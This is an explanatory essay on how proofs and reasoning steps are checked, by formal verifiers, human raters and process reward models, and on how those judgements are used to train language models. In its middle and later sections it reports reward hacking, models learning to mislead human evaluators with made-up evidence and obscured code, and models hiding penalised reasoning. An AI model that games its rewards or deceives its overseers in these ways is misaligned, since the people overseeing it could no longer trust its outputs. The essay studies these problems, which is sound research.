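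The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that people are usually not very good at checking a proof's formal correctness, but are quite good at spotting potential weaknesses. Agreement among readers doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses arguments that mathematicians accepted as proofs but that turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

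Until recently, formal checking was too laborious to replace human readers. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) noted that mathematicians had formalised few proofs. It also argued that formalisation could not settle the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's long work in number theory, because somebody would have to understand every detail of the argument, including the disputed ones, before writing it in a formal language.

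AI has made the practical half of this argument out of date. Many of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 came with formal versions that a checker had accepted, so nobody had to label the steps to find out whether the proofs were correct. The other half still partly holds. If an attempt to formalise a disputed proof fails, the proof may be wrong, or the person or model formalising it may have misunderstood it. A successful attempt is much more informative because it establishes the theorem, even if people still dispute the original proof.

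People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and it is easy to get this wrong. For example, Davies and colleagues used the theorem that if n is a whole number and n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then the last digit of n is 0, 4 or 6. Suppose somebody formalising it types n² − 1 by mistake. Since n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), it is prime only when n is 2, and then it equals 3. No number meets the condition, so the statement is true whatever it concludes about the last digit. The checker would accept a proof of it, and would also accept a proof that the last digit must be 7.

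A reader can find this mistake by trying an example such as n = 4, which the original theorem covers (4² + 1 = 17) and the mistyped one does not. Errors in a research-level theorem may be harder to find, because they can lie in any of the definitions the statement depends on. But a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so experts have less text to check.

Checking a proof formally also does not show that the accompanying written argument is sound. The formal version may fill a gap in a way the written argument does not suggest, or take another route. An expert grading the written argument could find a real flaw in it even though the theorem is true. A developer who wants to train a model to write sound explanations can use the formal version to confirm the result, but not to check every step of the text.

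Finally, a checker cannot determine whether a proof helps anyone understand why the theorem is true. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said of Mochizuki's papers that it is not enough for people to attest that they have read the argument, because "someone has to be able to explain it".

Mathematicians can be remarkably consistent in judging how well a proof explains its result, although this might seem the most subjective judgement of all. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition by how well they explained it, and found an extremely high level of agreement. They used comparative judgement, which combines many choices between pairs of proofs into one ranking. This averages out individual differences, and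 nobody has to decide how clear a proof must be to pass. Davies and colleagues cite a similar study in which mathematicians' comparisons of students' proofs were also highly reliable. Part of the disagreement about proofs may therefore come from mathematicians' different standards for an acceptable proof, rather than from which proofs they think are better.

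## What happens when human judgements of reasoning are used to train a model?

An examination usually ranks a candidate once, so the candidate has little chance to learn the examiner's habits. A model in training has far more chances, because developers repeatedly adjust it to make high-scoring text more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model for 10,400 steps on 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs in total (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Over that many attempts, a model can learn to exploit any habit of the raters that raises scores, even one too weak to matter in an examination.

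### From step labels to a trained model

Process supervision usually has four stages:

1. A language model, called the generator, writes step-by-step solutions to a set of problems.
2. People label the steps, often stopping at the first bad one.
3. Developers train a process reward model to predict the label of each step.
4. They use its predictions to choose among new solutions or to train the generator.

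When a reward model is used to choose among solutions, the generator stays unchanged. The generator writes many solutions to the same problem, and the reward model picks the one with the best score. Lightman and colleagues calculated each solution's score by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a solution with 10 steps scores 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, and one with 30 steps scores 0.55. That is reasonable if the probabilities are accurate. But if the reward model slightly underestimates the probability for every step, it penalises solutions for being long. Adding the step scores instead would favour long solutions.

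The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which developers train the generator to produce high-scoring outputs more often. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had the generator produce 96 versions of the next step, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and continued from there to the end of the solution. They then trained the generator to imitate these solutions.

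DeepSeek used a newer method that compares several complete outputs for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Process against outcome supervision

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind were the first to thoroughly compare the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used school mathematics problems and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

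The table gives results for six systems. Each generated 96 solutions per problem and then selected one, using either the most common answer or the reward model's scores. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right.

| How the generator learned | How the system selected a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
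| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show that training on final answers alone gave almost as many right answers as imitating human reasoning, but more of them rested on faulty steps. More surprisingly, the other rows show that the outcome reward model did about as well as the process reward model on both measures. The outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step was easier for the model than working out the final answer.

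They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps are more likely to lead to good outcomes. In medicine, for example, the Dutch record review found that most records without a diagnostic error still contained a reasoning fault, so labels based on the diagnosis would be a much poorer substitute for labels of the reasoning.

The trace errors are also uncertain because the annotators disagreed. The 3.4% trace error would rise to 6.8% if one annotator's objection were enough and fall to 0.0% if both had to object, because the two annotators never faulted the same solution. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is not meaningful, and even the gap between 11.4% and 19.8% is only moderately strong evidence of a real difference.

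Lightman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about process supervision a year later, using harder competition-style problems and far more step labels. They tested their reward models only by using them to select from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and did not train the generator with reinforcement learning.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
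| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both. Labelling enough solutions by hand would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model to label them. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision at every amount of data. It also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics examinations, solving 72.9% against 63.8%.

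The two studies disagree about whether process supervision produces more right answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale, since in their smaller comparison a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. That fits the 2022 result, though the harder problems may also have mattered. Both teams agree that checking only final answers gives credit to some faulty reasoning. But Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their answers, so their result shows that step labels help find right answers but doesn't show that the chosen solutions were better reasoned.

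### Random error and shared bias

Suppose physicians rate the quality of diagnostic traces but unintentionally add 0.05 to the score for each diagnosis listed. Trace A has a quality of 0.9 and lists 3 diagnoses, so it scores 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. Trace B has a quality of 0.6 but lists 12 diagnoses, so it scores 0.6 + 0.60 = 1.20, higher than the better trace.

Real ratings also contain random error. If each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that the raters' average puts trace B above trace A is as follows:

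| Number of raters | Random error only | Random error and shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 70% |
| 4 | 2% | 86% |
| 16 | Below 0.01% | 98% |

When all the raters share the habit of rewarding long lists, adding raters makes the wrong choice more certain.

Training then amplifies the habit. Suppose a model writes four traces for one patient, all with a quality of 0.6, listing 3, 6, 9 and 12 diagnoses. They score 0.75, 0.90, 1.05 and 1.20. DeepSeek's formula gives them advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so the model learns only to write longer lists from this patient. A bias of 0.005 per diagnosis instead of 0.05 would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A tiny bias can therefore steer training as strongly as a large one when the outputs are otherwise equally good.

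Random errors can also cause trouble if there are too few labels. Suppose only five traces in the training data mention a rare disease, and all five happened to get generous ratings. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for naming that disease. The raters' random errors then become a consistent error in the reward model, which the generator can exploit. Unlike a shared bias, this problem shrinks as developers collect more labels.

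*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists fatigue, subjectivity and ambiguous tasks as sources of error in human preference labels. It also describes statistical corrections that estimate how often a true label turns into a wrong one. These corrections can help with errors made by tired raters, but they cannot easily detect a habit all raters share.

Labelling instructions can also create a shared bias. Zeng and colleagues told their labelling model to mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. A generator trained on those labels would learn to avoid some steps that are correct but hard to check. Developers might accept this to keep the reasoning readable, but the labels would then measure ease of checking as well as correctness.

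### Evidence that training exploits raters

Process supervision is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF.

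In two of the three set-ups, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One set-up used a reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and the other used one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the third, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

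The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Set-up | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from evaluations of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
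| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely made the model's outputs more correct, but the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. They spent at least as long on the outputs as before, so laziness does not explain the rise. After training, the model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

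In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this experiment. The training software cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The language model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not be used to check its answers, so training could reward little except persuasiveness.

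The training was repeated with chatbot preferences, this time with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed close to 50%. This is strong evidence that a model with enough information can learn to be right rather than just persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original exploitation entirely to the missing text, but their control run weakens that claim. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so something else they had changed, such as the model, must have contributed. They also tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

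The original experiment still shows that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model learns mainly to persuade. It is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers would try to give the model and the raters the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real and say it has already caused problems in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

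DeepSeek ran into a related problem with a reward model for helpfulness. An earlier DeepSeek model created the training data by comparing each pair of answers four times, and the developers averaged the results. Averaging would not remove a preference for long answers, so they also made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the data. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that training for too long on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without doing the task better. They used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

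*VeriGate* (2026) warns that generators trained directly on the scores of process reward models can exploit systematic quirks in those scores without reasoning any better. Penalising unwanted content in a reasoning trace can also lead a model to hide that content instead of abandoning the behaviour behind it.

### Step labels without human labellers

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *STEPWISER* that having people label every step is generally infeasible for large, varied and difficult collections of problems. The usual replacement requires only problems with known answers. A model completes the solution several times from the end of a given step, and software checks the final answers. In the simplest version, the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

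If a step is labelled good when at least one of eight completions from it succeeds, the label measures whether the model can succeed from that point, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and recovers in 10% of its completions. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step will probably be labelled good. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail and the step is labelled bad.

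Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared such labels with the human ones in PRM800K. The labels matched 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. Larger models did not produce closer matches, perhaps because a stronger model recovers from more mistakes. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when another model read the completions and excluded those that had succeeded by correcting the step.

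*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a "good" label is especially doubtful when it rests on few successes. One success in eight attempts earns the same label as eight successes. But if every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected success rate is 20% after one success and 90% after eight.

Xie and colleagues also replaced labels with their reward model's predictions where the two strongly conflicted. This could reinforce the model's mistakes, but tests against human labels suggest that it helped. Together, the two corrections raised the model's score on ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, from 30.4 to 57.4.

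The practical gain was smaller. The researchers had reward models choose among eight solutions to each problem in four sets of mathematics questions.

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No choice: the generator's single most likely solution | 72.7% |
| Reward model trained on uncorrected labels | 71.5% |
| Most common answer | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained with both corrections | 75.9% |

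Using the uncorrected reward model gave slightly worse results than using none, and the corrected one only matched a simple vote. A reward model can therefore get much better at finding faulty steps without being much help in finding right answers.

Xiong and colleagues changed both the labels and the judge. They can label a step by how it changes the model's success rate, so a step that raises the rate from 10% to 50% counts as better than one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The simpler method would give both steps the same label. Their judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict. They train it to match the automatic labels, so a well-argued verdict can still repeat an error in those labels.

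*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that other researchers use formal verification software to produce the training labels. It argues that any process reward model can still be gamed because it predicts whether a step is good instead of checking it.

### Rewards for checkable answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 reasoning model, without judging its reasoning steps. Software checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the known answers and ran its programs on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the required format, but none for the quality of its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

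Guo and colleagues gave three reasons for setting process reward models aside:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A process reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the work.

Later research has partly answered the first objection. Xiong and colleagues found that dividing a solution at line breaks often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, so they trained the generator to divide its reasoning into self-contained parts. The second objection is harder to answer outside mathematics, because experts in other fields often disagree about whether a step is sound. The third applies to any learned reward, but it matters most when software could check the answer instead.

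Guo and colleagues found process reward models good at choosing among solutions and guiding a search, but thought that the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. They did not claim that process supervision can never work. Their account of these attempts gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what one successful developer decided than of how much process supervision would have added.

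Rewarding only the final answer wastes some information, because it discourages the correct early steps of a wrong solution along with the mistakes that follow. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions contained at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of a solution was correct. This is one reason researchers were still developing process rewards in 2026.

The method also needs answers that software can check reliably. Guo and colleagues say that rewards based on such checks are hard to build for tasks like writing, and for these they relied on human-written examples and only a short period of reinforcement learning.

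### Where human judgement still enters

Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, which brought DeepSeek back to expert judgement later in 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wrote a rubric for proofs in ordinary language. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scores 0. Mathematical experts used it to score a sample of proofs written by a model. The developers then trained another model, the verifier, to describe each proof's faults and predict the expert's score:

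reward for the score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If an expert gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 0, the reward would be 0.5. As in medical examinations, two raters can agree on a score without agreeing on the fault, so under this formula a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reason.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques as well, and trained a "meta-verifier" to imitate those grades. The verifier now earned a high reward only if the faults it described were real and justified its score. The average quality of its critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also supplied part of the training reward, so the verifier may have achieved some of this gain by learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier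 rates highly but that are no better.

The developers used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs. As the proofs improved, faults became harder for people to find, so the developers automated the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checked each reported fault to confirm or reject it. A proof with no confirmed fault scored 1, and the developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Repeated checks make the verifier less likely to miss a fault by chance, but they cannot reveal a kind of fault that it never detects.

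The best evidence that the method worked came from experts who graded the finished proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Human judgement also shaped the standard at the start, but models did most of the scoring between then and the final grading.

Researchers have also built process reward models for medicine. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes one that scores a model-written note statement by statement, with guidance from medical experts. In the paper's examples, it gives low scores to an invented referral to a neurologist and to a plan that omits an MRI scan. These are mostly errors of fact or omission, which are easier to judge than whether the findings justify a diagnosis.

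*BioPRM* (2026) extends step-by-step checking to biology laboratory protocols and cites similar work on scientific and medical reasoning. But *PRO-Step* notes that most research on process reward models still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. The disagreements among medical examiners matter most outside formal reasoning, where process supervision is least developed.

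Developers who train without human step labels still use such labels to test their methods, as Xie and colleagues did with PRM800K and ProcessBench. A test set needs far fewer labels than a training set, so several experts can judge each solution independently, and developers can report where the experts disagree.
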